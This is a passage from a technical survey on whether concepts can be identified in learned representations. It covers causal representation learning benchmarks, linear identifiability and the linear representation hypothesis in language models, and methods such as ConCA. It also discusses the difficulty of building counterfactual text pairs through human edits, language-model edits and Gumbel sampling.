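The contrastive method of Buchholz and others used 10,000 images from the undisturbed system and another 10,000 for each factor, taken under an intervention on that factor. On simulated images it had an MCC of 0.89, and its graph was two edits (adding, removing or reversing an arrow) away from the correct one. On real images the MCC fell to 0.29 and the average number of edits rose to 7.6. An equal blend of five independent factors has a correlation of 0.45 with each, so 0.29 suggests that the learned coordinates missed much of the information about the factors, though strongly curved relationships could also lower the score. The method assumes noise-free mixing, and noise is the main difference between the two datasets, so high sensitivity to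 noise most likely explains the worse results on real images.

A multiview method by Yao and others (2024) is meant to recover the factors shared by different kinds of measurement. It recovered the three brightness levels from the images and light sensors. But it failed to recover the polariser angles from the images and angle sensors, even though each angle sensor reading is almost a copy of the angle. Only the network for the sensor readings learned the angle.

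CITRIS, a method by Lippe and others (2022), uses sequences in which interventions target at most one factor at each step, and the learner knows which one. On average, its learned coordinates explained 9% of the variance in the factors they were meant to match when tested on real data, and 12% on simulated data.

The multiview method and CITRIS performed about equally badly on both kinds of data, so real-world noise cannot fully explain their poor results. Gamella and colleagues reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers, searched over many training settings and got help from the developers of two of the methods, but they could not rule out that different network designs or more data would have helped. They also omitted a CITRIS model-selection step that requires the true factors, because a user would not have them.

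These failures show that a method can fall far short of its guarantee on a system with only five factors and fairly simple physics. They do not contradict the theorems, which apply when a model fits unlimited data perfectly and the assumptions hold exactly. The test is also easier than most applications in one respect, because the researchers set the inputs themselves and could make the causal relationships between the factors follow each method's assumptions exactly. Nobody can arrange this for naturally occurring data.

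## What is already identifiable in a language model's representations?

Language models have already learned representations from huge amounts of text, without specially designed pairs or interventions. Developers train them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Let x be the text so far and y the next token. The final layer of the model turns x into a vector f(x) with d coordinates, which is its representation of the text. The model also stores a vector v(y) for every token in its vocabulary. It then gives each token the probability

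p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·v(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·v(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

The next token works like an auxiliary variable, since it is observed, it is not computed from x, and each possible token adds a constraint on the same f(x). The exponent also resembles the score in generalized contrastive learning, because it is a sum with one term per coordinate, f₁(x)v₁(y) + … + f_d(x)v_d(y). But each term here is a product, while in contrastive learning it could be any function of a hidden unit and u. If we mix the coordinates of f with an invertible matrix, we can change the token vectors to keep the exponent the same. So f is at most linearly identifiable, as when u changes only the means of normal factors.

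### Two models with the same predictions

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a partial identifiability result for the case where a second model, with representation f′ and token vectors v′, gives every token the same probability as the first model after every text.

1. For any two tokens a and b, the ratio of their probabilities does not contain the denominator. Its logarithm is f(x)·(v(a) − v(b)).
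2. The two models agree on this ratio, so f(x)·(v(a) − v(b)) = f′(x)·(v′(a) − v′(b)).
3. Choose d pairs of tokens. Put the differences between their vectors into the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If L and L′ are invertible, f(x) = (L′L⁻¹)ᵀf′(x).

The matrix in step 4 is the same for every text, so the two representations differ only by an invertible linear map.

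Step 4 relies on the *diversity condition*, which requires d pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. This takes at least d + 1 tokens. The condition is much easier to satisfy than the variability assumption of nonlinear ICA. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 has 4,096 coordinates, so it needs at least 4,097 tokens, and its vocabulary has 32,000. Roeder and colleagues also argue that random starting weights make exact linear dependence practically impossible.

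The theorem compares two models with each other, not with the factors that produced the text. It would still hold if both models represented tense in the same tangled, nonlinear way.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, worked out what remains true without the diversity condition. Suppose a model has three coordinates, but all the differences between its token vectors lie in the plane of the first two. The third coordinate of f(x) then has no effect on any prediction, so it could encode anything, such as the number of vowels in the text. Marconato and colleagues proved that two models make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their representations that affect the predictions. The two models may have different numbers of coordinates.

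Some linear properties therefore hold either in every model with given predictions or in none. For example, in some models, the representation of a text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" may be a linear function, plus a constant, of the representation of the text alone. A linear classifier can then predict the model's answer from the text's representation without the question. If one model has this property in the part of its representations that affects predictions, so does every model with the same predictions.

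Parallel differences, such as "easy" to "easiest" and "lucky" to "luckiest", are also shared only within that part, so the theorem does not explain why researchers often see them when they plot the whole vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in practice, or that training may tend to produce models in which the irrelevant part is small.

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem can apply to them only approximately. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, measuring how well linear maps could align the models' representations. The last layers aligned better than the three earlier layers they tried. This fits the theorem, which covers only the layer just before the predictions. In a smaller experiment on images, alignment improved with more data and larger networks.

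### Concepts as directions

Linear identifiability does not tell us how a model represents any particular concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts correspond to directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made it precise with counterfactual word pairs, such as "king" and "queen", which differ in one concept. For example, suppose a model has two coordinates and these four word vectors:

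| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
| French | roi (1, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

Going from male to female adds (1, 0) in either language, and going from English to French adds (1, 1) for either gender. Park and colleagues call a concept linearly represented in the word vectors if the differences for all its pairs point in the same direction, even if they vary in length.

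They proved that this direction also measures the concept. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the log odds of "queen" are f(x)·(1, 0). But adding (1, 0) to f(x) is a poor way to change the gender of the output, because it raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 but also raises those of "roi" over "king" by (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1. Adding (1, −1) still raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. The steering vector for a concept may therefore point in a different direction from the difference between its words.

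The ordinary angle between the two concept directions, 45 degrees, has no meaning because another model with the same predictions could have a different angle. Park and colleagues therefore replace the dot product a·b with a *causal inner product*, aᵀMb. They choose M so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are orthogonal. Multiplying a concept's word direction by M gives its steering direction.

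To estimate M, they assume that knowing one concept's value for a random word from the vocabulary says little about the other concept. M can then be the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. For the four words above, this gives

M = 4 × [1, −1; −1, 2],

with a semicolon between rows. The product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is now 0, and M times (1, 0) is 4 × (1, −1), the steering direction found above. This choice is convenient but not unique, because orthogonality alone leaves d numbers in M undetermined.

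### Are the differences really parallel?

The evidence for linear directions depends on the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Park and colleagues found them in LLaMA-2 for gender, translation, plural forms and the relation between countries and capitals, but not for the relation between parts and wholes. Results with older word vectors were also mixed. GloVe vectors solved 75% of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") on one test, but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

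*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each translated word pair, the researchers averaged the differences of all the other pairs and checked whether the held-out difference pointed the same way. It generally did, whereas random differences showed no such tendency. The effect was clear for English and French but weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. Most contrasts that shared no language were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Adding the contrast vectors changed the odds of individual words but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

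Orthogonality is much weaker evidence than parallel differences. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so almost any two concepts will look orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality reported by Park and colleagues appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Marinov and colleagues accept that chance can produce near-orthogonality, and put more weight on the exceptions, which tend to involve related languages. Their held-out test of parallel differences avoids this problem because random differences do not point in the same direction.

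Some concepts don't seem to have a single direction. Lee and colleagues list studies in which days of the week lie on a circle, and others in which a relation is linear only if the related words often occur together, as countries and capitals do but companies and their chief executives do not. A search for a direction can also fail because researchers looked for the wrong factor. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

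A direction found with one kind of example may also fail on another. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) studied the change from two to three in 46 image models, using pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. In every model, the differences lined up within each kind of picture, but a direction from one kind detectably matched the differences in another in only 47% of cases. For the change from dry to wet, the figure was 18%. Language models may do better, since the word "three" appears in texts about both fingers and digits, but the result is still a reason to test a direction on texts unlike those used to find it.

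Word pairs also cover only some concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no pair of single tokens corresponds to truthfulness, and that the two tokens in a pair may differ in several concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and tests it on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

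These results are hard to combine into one verdict because the linear representation hypothesis has several versions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every concept is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The counterexamples rule out only the strong version, and almost no evidence could rule out the weak one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) separates the versions by which representations they treat as the same. If representations that differ by an invertible matrix count as the same, it is meaningful to call two differences parallel but not to measure angles.

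### Mixtures of log-posteriors

In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) try to explain why predicting the next token would produce directions for concepts. They assume that a combination of discrete concepts z, such as past tense, plural and formal, generates both the text x and the next token y. The concepts may depend on each other in any way, but given z, x provides no further information about y.

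The result concerns the posterior p(z | x), the probability of a combination of concepts given the text. For every combination z, the rules of probability give

log p(y | x) = log p(y | z) + log p(z | x) − log p(z | x, y).

Average both sides over z, weighting each combination by p(z | y). The left side does not change. The first term on the right becomes a constant for each token, the second becomes a weighted sum of log-posteriors, and the third is left over. Now subtract the same equation for a reference token y₀ and solve for f(x), as in the proof by Roeder and colleagues. If the leftover term is negligible,

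f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z | x) for every combination z] + b,

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The representation is therefore approximately a linear mixture of log-posteriors. If two texts differ only in one yes-or-no concept, the difference between their representations lies roughly along one direction, which would explain the parallel differences.

This requires the diversity condition, and the text and next token together must nearly determine the concepts. The tokens used in the proof must also have almost the same distribution over concepts, meaning that p(z | y) is close to p(z | y₀). This last condition is a weak point because it shrinks the mixture of log-posteriors along with the leftover term, since the entries of A come from the differences between these distributions. The theorem bounds the leftover term but does not show that it is small compared with the mixture.

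There are also far too many log-posteriors to recover from f(x) alone. 27 yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million combinations, but f(x) has at most a few thousand coordinates, so A is not invertible, unlike the matrix that relates two models with the same predictions.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on 27 concepts from Park and colleagues. For each concept, they computed a difference vector and trained a linear classifier. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families, each difference vector aligned well with its own concept's classifier and poorly with the others. This result matches the theory, but the test is weak because the difference vectors and classifiers came from the same word pairs, and unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions anyway.

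### Concept Component Analysis

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to undo the mixture. Under similar conditions, but with the text alone nearly determining the concepts, they replace the posteriors of whole combinations with those of single concepts. The 27 yes-or-no concepts then require only 54 log-posteriors, two for each. Their method, ConCA, trains an encoder and a decoder on a language model's representations:

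ẑ = R(W_e f(x) + b_e),  f̂(x) = W_d ẑ + b_d.

R is a normalisation or dropout step that limits overfitting. Training minimises

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² + α · (sparsity penalty on exp(ẑ)).

An SAE has a similar structure to ConCA, but its penalty applies to the latents themselves, where 0 means inactive. In ConCA, a unit is meant to be a log-posterior, so 0 means that the concept is certainly present, and a probability of 0.01 corresponds to −4.6. ConCA therefore applies its penalty to the exponential of each unit, which turns the log-posterior back into a probability. In practice, it uses smoother functions such as SoftPlus, because the exponential made training unstable.

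It is not clear why this penalty should pick out the true concepts. The experiments mainly used an L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values. The probabilities of a concept's values sum to 1, so with the exact exponential, the true solution would have a penalty equal to the number of concepts for every text. One value of a yes-or-no concept always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the true probabilities are not sparse unless most concepts have many possible values.

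Liu and colleagues tried 12 versions, combining four kinds of normalisation or dropout with three substitutes for the exponential. They trained these versions on 200 million tokens of text, using representations from Pythia models of three sizes, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. To score each method, they trained a linear classifier on the word pairs for each of the 27 concepts and correlated its estimate of the log-posterior with a learned unit. The best version averaged a correlation of about 0.70–0.80, compared with 0.60–0.70 for three kinds of SAE. In the 2025 paper, which used a similar score, all four kinds of SAE scored below 0.80.

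ConCA's lead is fairly consistent across models, but the score does not show that a unit represents only one concept. In the 2025 version, the best-matching unit is chosen separately for each concept, so one unit that responds to two concepts could be the best match for both. The practical benefit is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on the learned units for 113 other tasks, with 4 to 128 examples each. ConCA often did better than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. It also did better in nearly all of eight tests where the test data differed systematically from the training data.

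### Recovering only the chosen concepts

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) shows how additional datasets can separate a few concepts without recovering everything else. It defines a simple concept as a direction a in the space of latent factors. If the concept has the value b in an observation, that observation's latent factors z satisfy a·z = b, which defines a flat slice of the space (an affine subspace). A compound concept such as "small and dark red" fixes several such values at once.

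The learner has one unfiltered dataset and several *concept-conditional* datasets, each filtered to keep observations in which certain concepts are near certain values. The filtering is noisy, so a filtered dataset has density

p_C(z) ∝ p(z) · q(b − a·z),

where q is a normal density with mean 0. When we compare a filtered dataset with the unfiltered one, p(z) cancels. This leaves a quadratic function of a·z, so it doesn't matter how the factors depend on each other. This makes filtering easier than intervening, since a collection of large objects can also contain more red ones than usual.

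Rajendran and colleagues proved that n + 2 datasets are typically enough to identify n simple concepts, up to order, scale and a constant shift. For size and colour, four datasets could suffice:

1. all images
2. images with size near 2
3. images with colour near 1
4. images with size near 1 and colour near 3

The values in the fourth dataset must differ from those in the second and third. For any two concepts, some dataset must also filter on the first but not the second. The method does not require knowing which concepts each dataset filters on. The number of datasets depends only on the number of concepts to be learned, so learning five concepts requires seven datasets even if there are 1,000 latent factors. Adapting the older iVAE proof would require 2n + 1 datasets for n concepts, including the unfiltered one, or 11 for five concepts.

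In simulations with nonlinear mixing, a contrastive method recovered two of three dimensions with an MCC of 0.96, three of four with an MCC of 0.92, and four of eight with an MCC of 0.87. The simulated data followed the assumed filtering exactly, but with real text, the noise is unlikely to be normal with the same variance in every dataset.

The language-model experiment assumed that LLaMA-7B already represents truthfulness as a direction, so it did not test the theorem directly. An existing method finds a steering vector by averaging the differences between the model's representations of true and false answers to the same questions. Averaging cancels differences in other concepts if they vary at random, but not if, for example, the true answers are usually longer. Rajendran and colleagues instead used a weighted average that favored questions similar to the current one. Accuracy on TruthfulQA,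 a test of common misconceptions, was 25.7% without steering, 28.8% with the plain average and 29.5% with the weighted one. The weighted average also raised the model's prediction loss more, from 2.16 to 2.61, compared with 2.41 for the plain average.

### Why directions do not give one concept per coordinate

Without such additional data, a perfect linear representation can still mix concepts in every coordinate. Let s be the log odds of female over male for the next word, and t the log odds of French over English. Here are two models with the same four-word vocabulary:

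| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Representation f(x) | (s, t) | (s + t, t − s) |
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| roi | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| reine | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The second representation is the first multiplied by the matrix [1, 1; −1, 1]. For a text with s = 2 and t = 1, the representations are (2, 1) and (3, −1), and the dot products with the four word vectors are 0, 2, 1 and 3 in both models. Both therefore give "king" a probability of 3%, "queen" 24%, "roi" 9% and "reine" 64%. The predictions also agree for every other text, so training on next tokens alone cannot favour either model.

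The second model satisfies the linear representation hypothesis. The difference between "queen" and "king" equals that between "reine" and "roi", and a linear classifier can recover s exactly as half the first coordinate minus half the second. But each of its coordinates depends on both concepts. If s falls to −2 and t stays at 1, the first model's representation changes from (2, 1) to (−2, 1), and the second's changes from (3, −1) to (−1, 3). The causal inner product does not fix this, because the two concept directions in the second model are already perpendicular but not aligned with the axes.

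Neurons are a further step away, because they are inside the layers that compute f(x), and the theorem places no constraint on them. Even in the first model, four neurons could produce the coordinate s as

s = ½[ReLU(s + t) − ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(t − s) + ReLU(s − t)],

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The coordinate carries only gender, but every neuron responds to both gender and language. Texts that differ only in gender could at least distinguish the two models' coordinates, because they change one coordinate in the first model and both in the second.

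## Which texts can serve as pairs, auxiliary variables or interventions?

Liu and colleagues point out that even human annotators find it hard to write pairs of texts that differ in exactly one concept. Researchers therefore use signals that are easier to obtain, each resembling one of the theoretical settings.

| Signal | Setting it resembles | Assumption most at risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive prompts ("The user is a woman" and "The user is a man") | Pairs with a known changed set | The model's internal concept follows the wording | Almost nothing |
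| Minimal edits by people | Pairs with a known shared set | Unlisted concepts stay fixed | Several paid workers per text |
| Edits by a language model | The same | Errors are unrelated to the concept | Some computing, plus checks |
| Translations and paraphrases | Pairs that always share their content | The meaning stays exactly the same | Free where parallel texts exist |
| Neighbouring tokens or sentences | Sequences with sparse changes | Concepts change independently | Free |
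| Topic, author or language labels | An auxiliary variable | Concepts are independent given the label | Usually free |

A contrastive prompt changes the words a model reads, but it may not change how the model represents the user. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) uses dialogues in which some context, such as "Known detail: user = woman", suggests an attribute of the user. It keeps only those where the model's answers to several questions agree with that attribute. Even then, unless the prompts vary their wording, a unit that detects the word "woman" could be mistaken for one that represents the user's gender.

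A text and its translation share most of their meaning but differ in language, much as two crops of a photograph can show the same animal. The theorem on content and style would then recover the meaning only as a block, without separating the factors within it. Translators also have to add information when they choose between French "tu" and "vous" for English "you", because the original may not specify the level of formality.

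Neighbouring passages can serve as pairs without annotation. Huang and colleagues trained an encoder on a model's activations for 16 tokens of web text, so that a second network could predict the next 16 tokens. This training favours concepts that persist, such as topic and language. But topic and language usually stay fixed throughout a document, so neighbouring passages give little evidence for separating the two. Text also changes more abruptly than video, since a new speaker can change the tense, sentiment and formality at once.

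Concepts are rarely independent even given a label. One author's angry reviews, for example, may still be longer and less formal than their other reviews. The general theorem for auxiliary variables requires 2n + 1 values of the variable for n concepts, so 27 concepts would require 55 topics or languages. One could instead treat each author's texts as data from a soft intervention, but two authors differ in many mechanisms, not just one.

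Matching texts on their labels can also produce pairs. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) obtained 19,684 training pairs from human edits of restaurant reviews, and 74,574 by matching real reviews on their labels. Two matched reviews may describe different restaurants, so they share only what the labels cover. Such pairs suit match pairing, where everything outside the shared set takes a new value, but not methods that expect few changes per pair.

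### Six sentence pairs

Whether a set of pairs can separate its concepts depends on which concepts change together. Here are six pairs with three concepts, each with two values: sentiment (positive or negative), tense (past or present) and formality (formal or casual).

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Changed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The staff are super nice. | The staff were super nice. | Tense |
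| 2 | The soup was most unpleasant. | The soup is most unpleasant. | Tense |
| 3 | The staff were super nice. | The staff were super rude. | Sentiment |
| 4 | The soup is most unpleasant. | The soup is most agreeable. | Sentiment |
| 5 | The room is most agreeable. | The room is super gross. | Sentiment, formality |
| 6 | The staff were most discourteous. | The staff are super nice. | All three |

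In these pairs, formality never changes without sentiment, which leaves the sentiment coordinate ambiguous. It only has to stay fixed in pairs 1 and 2, where formality is fixed too, so it could be "sentiment plus formality". The formality coordinate must stay fixed in pairs 1 to 4, so it cannot depend on tense or sentiment. Adding the pair "The staff were super rude" and "The staff were most discourteous" would resolve the ambiguity. Only formality changes between these sentences, so the sentiment coordinate would have to stay fixed and could not include formality.

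This reasoning assumes that the learner is given the changed sets. If it isn't, two-valued concepts can lead it to a false description. Say that a sentence "matches" if it is formal and positive or casual and negative. The learner could describe the sentences by matching, tense and formality, with matching in place of sentiment. Matching stays the same when sentiment and formality both flip, so the six pairs contain 7 changes under this description, compared with 9 under the true one. A learner trained to make changes sparse would therefore choose the false description. A pair that changes only formality adds one change to the true description and two to the false one, so it would take three such pairs to make the true description sparser. Continuous factors largely avoid this problem, because a function of two factors will almost never stay the same when both take new random values.

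Real editing instructions contain the same ambiguity. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) tells a language model that changing the gender of "a gay man" gives "a gay woman". This edit changes one concept if the concepts are gender and being gay, but two if they are gender and the gender the person is attracted to. Whoever wrote the instructions chose the concepts, and the learner picks up that choice from the pairs.

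### How clean are human edits?

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), the largest careful test of human edits, started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. It asked crowdworkers to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, and to leave everything else alone. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled each text for all four aspects.

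In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal, so the workers almost always changed what they were asked to change. They may have changed other things too. Abraham and colleagues partly addressed this by counting two texts as an edit pair only if their labels differed for a single aspect, but the labels do not cover length, tone or level of detail. In one of their toy examples, removing the food opinion from "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gives "Excellent decor, but rude waiter", which is also shorter. Another edit makes the noise aspect positive by adding praise for the music, which a reader might count as ambiance.

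Many of the edits were also far from minimal. The normalised edit distance, roughly the share of a text that changed, had peaks at 0.28 and 0.77. Coverage was uneven too, with 1,316 pairs contrasting negative with unmentioned food but only 208 for noise.

Stricter limits on editing would not necessarily help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a program swapped a single word. A review beginning "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast to play it" became one beginning "Fortunately", although the rest of the sentence still explained why the writer wanted to buy the game. The paper's own method keeps the main nouns and rewrites the rest more freely. The results read more naturally and flip the sentiment more reliably, but one rewritten film review also acquired a reference to the director Jean Renoir. Such additions do little harm when the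 texts are used to train sentiment classifiers, as the paper intended, but when the texts are used to separate concepts, the additions enlarge the set of factors that differ between the original and the rewrite.

### Pairs written by language models

Language models can produce these edits much more cheaply, but they tend to change correlated concepts together. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured this with four attributes that a program can score: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each text is a point in four dimensions, and each request is a vector from that point to a target. They made 2,048 requests, each for changes in three attributes, and compared the requested vector with the actual one.

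Their measure of side effects, orthogonality, is the length of the part of the actual movement at right angles to the request, divided by the length of the whole movement. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median of 0.718, an angle of about 46 degrees, so the off-target part was slightly longer than the on-target part. The off-target part includes changes to the three requested attributes in the wrong proportions, as well as change in the fourth.

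In a test with two attributes, the model also made a text more formal when asked only to make it harder to read. It landed further from the target when a request went against this correlation, as in "harder to read but less formal" (median distance 0.535), than when a request followed it (0.404). Such errors leave out pairs in which difficulty and formality change in opposite directions, which are the pairs that would separate the two concepts.

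Telling the model to change nothing else did not solve the problem. Taking the best of several attempts helped, but slowly. Chang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to hit the target in the two-attribute setting. Its average distance from the target fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but its orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The low starting value is partly misleading, since the untrained model had returned 13% of the texts unchanged. Those texts have no side effects, but they are useless as pairs because the intended concept has not changed either.

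Side effects can be harder to predict for concepts that a program cannot score. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025) reports that when Llama 3 8B edited texts to be more humorous, the edited version came out more melodramatic in every comparison and more manipulative in 99% of them. These figures come from a table of failures, so they are weak evidence about the typical edit. Both studies also used models older than the best models of late 2026, which may make fewer such errors.

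Recent work adds filters. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model may declare an edit infeasible, and Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite. Automatic checks then confirm, for example, that the gender markers agree with the edit and that the new text has 0.75 to 1.30 times as many words as the old one. *VoirDire* (2026) limits word overlap and length, and its prompt for shortening reviews requires the model to keep every fact, number and name. Filters like these catch the side effects their designers anticipated, but a text can still grow by 30% and pass the first paper's word-count check, so length could vary with the concept if edits in one direction usually add words.

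### Rewriting twice

Some errors from unintended changes in a rewritten text cancel if the language model rewrites it a second time. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score a language model's responses. They found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it was asked to change. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for positive sentiment and 1 for clean spelling. Rewriting a negative review with typos into a positive one then raises the score by 3, which overstates the effect of sentiment. If GPT-4o turns the positive version back into a negative one, both rewritten texts have clean spelling, and their scores differ by 2, the effect of sentiment alone.

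Reber and colleagues proved that this gives the correct average effect under two main conditions. The side changes must have the same distribution in both rewriting directions, and their effect on the score must add to the concept's effect without interacting with it. For example, if negative rewrites tend to be longer than positive ones, the first condition fails and the bias remains.

An unbiased average is enough for a method that averages the differences between paired representations, if the side changes have an additive effect on the representations. Methods that require shared concepts to be equal in every pair need more than that. Typos meet this stricter requirement because the model always corrects them, but tone may not if each rewrite gives the text a new tone at random.

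### Why a rewrite is not an intervention on the author

Suppose a diner enjoyed the lobster and wrote a review. If the lobster had been bad, the diner might have complained about it, but might also have skipped dessert, judged the waiter more harshly and written less. An intervention on the food would include all these effects. An editor who replaces "excellent lobster" with "terrible lobster" in the finished review produces none of them.

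Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, discuss a harder case, a news commentary about Donald Trump. An editor can delete the adjectives, but replacing the politician would also affect the topics, the other people mentioned and the choice of adjectives. Deleting his name is not enough, because a classifier could probably still identify him from the rest of the text. Feder and colleagues therefore changed the representation instead of the text. They gave the language model BERT additional training that penalises it for retaining the target concept and rewards it for retaining a chosen related concept. The target concept's effect is then the difference between a classifier's predictions with the original representation and with the new one.

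CausaLM avoids writing counterfactual texts, but it still assumes that one can change a concept without changing the others. In tests on real edits by Abraham and colleagues, it predicted the effect of an edit on a sentiment classifier less accurately than a simple baseline, which finds a real review with the desired labels and uses it in place of the edited one.

A pair of texts can include the consequences of an intervention if the researcher controls the whole process that produces the text. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) define causal models with at least eight concepts each. In their model of job applications, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the applicant's quality. For each counterfactual pair, they change one concept and update the concepts that depend on it, with the noise held fixed. GPT-4o then writes a new text from the updated concepts.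 Both texts use the same author persona and template, and GPT-4o runs without random sampling.

Toker and colleagues then compared ways of predicting how such a change affects a model's output. Editing the text with a language model gave an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best method of matching real examples. Earlier work using CEBaB had found the opposite. They suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which CEBaB uses as its standard of comparison, but that a human edit may not reflect what the underlying causes would have produced.

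An edit can be more useful than a true intervention for separating concepts. Changing an applicant's gender in the causal model may also change education and experience, while a good edit changes only gender. Edits are therefore a reasonable substitute for obtaining pairs that differ in only a few known concepts, but a poor one for learning which concepts cause which. The edited text should also be something a person might plausibly write, because a model may respond differently to odd text for reasons unrelated to the concept.

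Rewriting a text intervenes on a language model's input, not directly on its internal variables. Any change in the activations must come from the new words, but those words may affect several internal variables at once. For example, a model that reads that the waiter was rude may also represent the restaurant as cheap, even if no annotator would say that the edit changed the price.

### Texts produced by changing a model

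To intervene on the model itself, researchers change its parameters or activations and see how its text changes. Generating a new text is not enough, because random sampling would make it different anyway. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, solve this by keeping the randomness fixed. They describe sampling as adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the highest total. The numbers follow a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, which gives every token its correct probability. Their algorithm has three steps:

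1. Take a text from the original model and draw random numbers that are consistent with it, meaning that each observed token would have won.
2. Change the model.
3. Generate a new text with the same random numbers.

For example, suppose "Paris" has a score of 2 and "Rome" a score of 1, and the random numbers added to them are 0.3 and 0.5. "Paris" wins by 2.3 to 1.5. If the intervention changes the scores to 0.5 and 2, "Rome" wins by 2.5 to 0.8. Since the random numbers are the same in both cases, the intervention must have caused the difference.

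One experiment used MEMIT, a fact-editing method, to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL. This edit was the most precise intervention tested. For sentences that began with the first words of random Wikipedia sentences, the edit distance between originals and counterfactuals was 10–15%, although nearly all should have stayed the same. Among 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% of the counterfactuals moved it to Rome. Some also changed other details, such as its founding date from 1308 to 1108. Small differences grow because each token depends on the earlier ones.

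The counterfactuals also depend on the assumed sampling scheme. Ravfogel and colleagues note that other schemes give the same probabilities before and after every intervention, but different counterfactual texts. The model's probabilities alone do not determine what it "would have written", so these pairs require their own identifiability assumption.

*Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) changed the gender in an encoder's representation of short biographies and trained a second model to turn the result back into text. Annotators read 86% of the originally male biographies as female and 82% of the originally female ones as male. But in one example, the date of a lawyer's award also changed from 2017–2018 to 2016, and the text now mentioned a family law practice. The conversion back to text may have caused some of these extra changes, since biographies rebuilt without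 any intervention were already simpler than the originals. Comparing the edited text with an unedited reconstruction would remove errors common to both, as rewriting twice does.

### Nested, invisible and unlisted concepts

Some concepts exist only when another is present. A review that does not mention the food expresses no opinion of it, so no edit can remove the mention of food and keep the opinion. Like formality in the six pairs, "mentions food" never changes by itself, without the opinion changing too, but here the missing pair cannot exist. Theorems that require every combination of factors to be possible do not apply to such hierarchies.

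Other concepts can change without changing the text. "They put bread on every table" may be in the past or present tense, and Liu and colleagues give the speaker's intent as another example. Their approximate result does not require an invertible mixing function because different values of such concepts can produce the same text.

Feder and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unclear which concepts generate a text and how many are needed to cover it. *MCCE* (2024) simulates this problem by hiding one or two of CEBaB's four aspects from methods that estimate concept effects. If an unlisted concept changes whenever a listed one does, it will end up in the listed concept's coordinate, and nobody will think to write the pair that would separate them.

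## Can text pairs separate concepts in a trained language model?

The simplest way to use text pairs is to average the differences between their representations, as in the TruthfulQA experiment. The resulting difference-of-means vector can serve as a steering vector. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal among the concepts for which researchers have found vectors from contrastive prompts.

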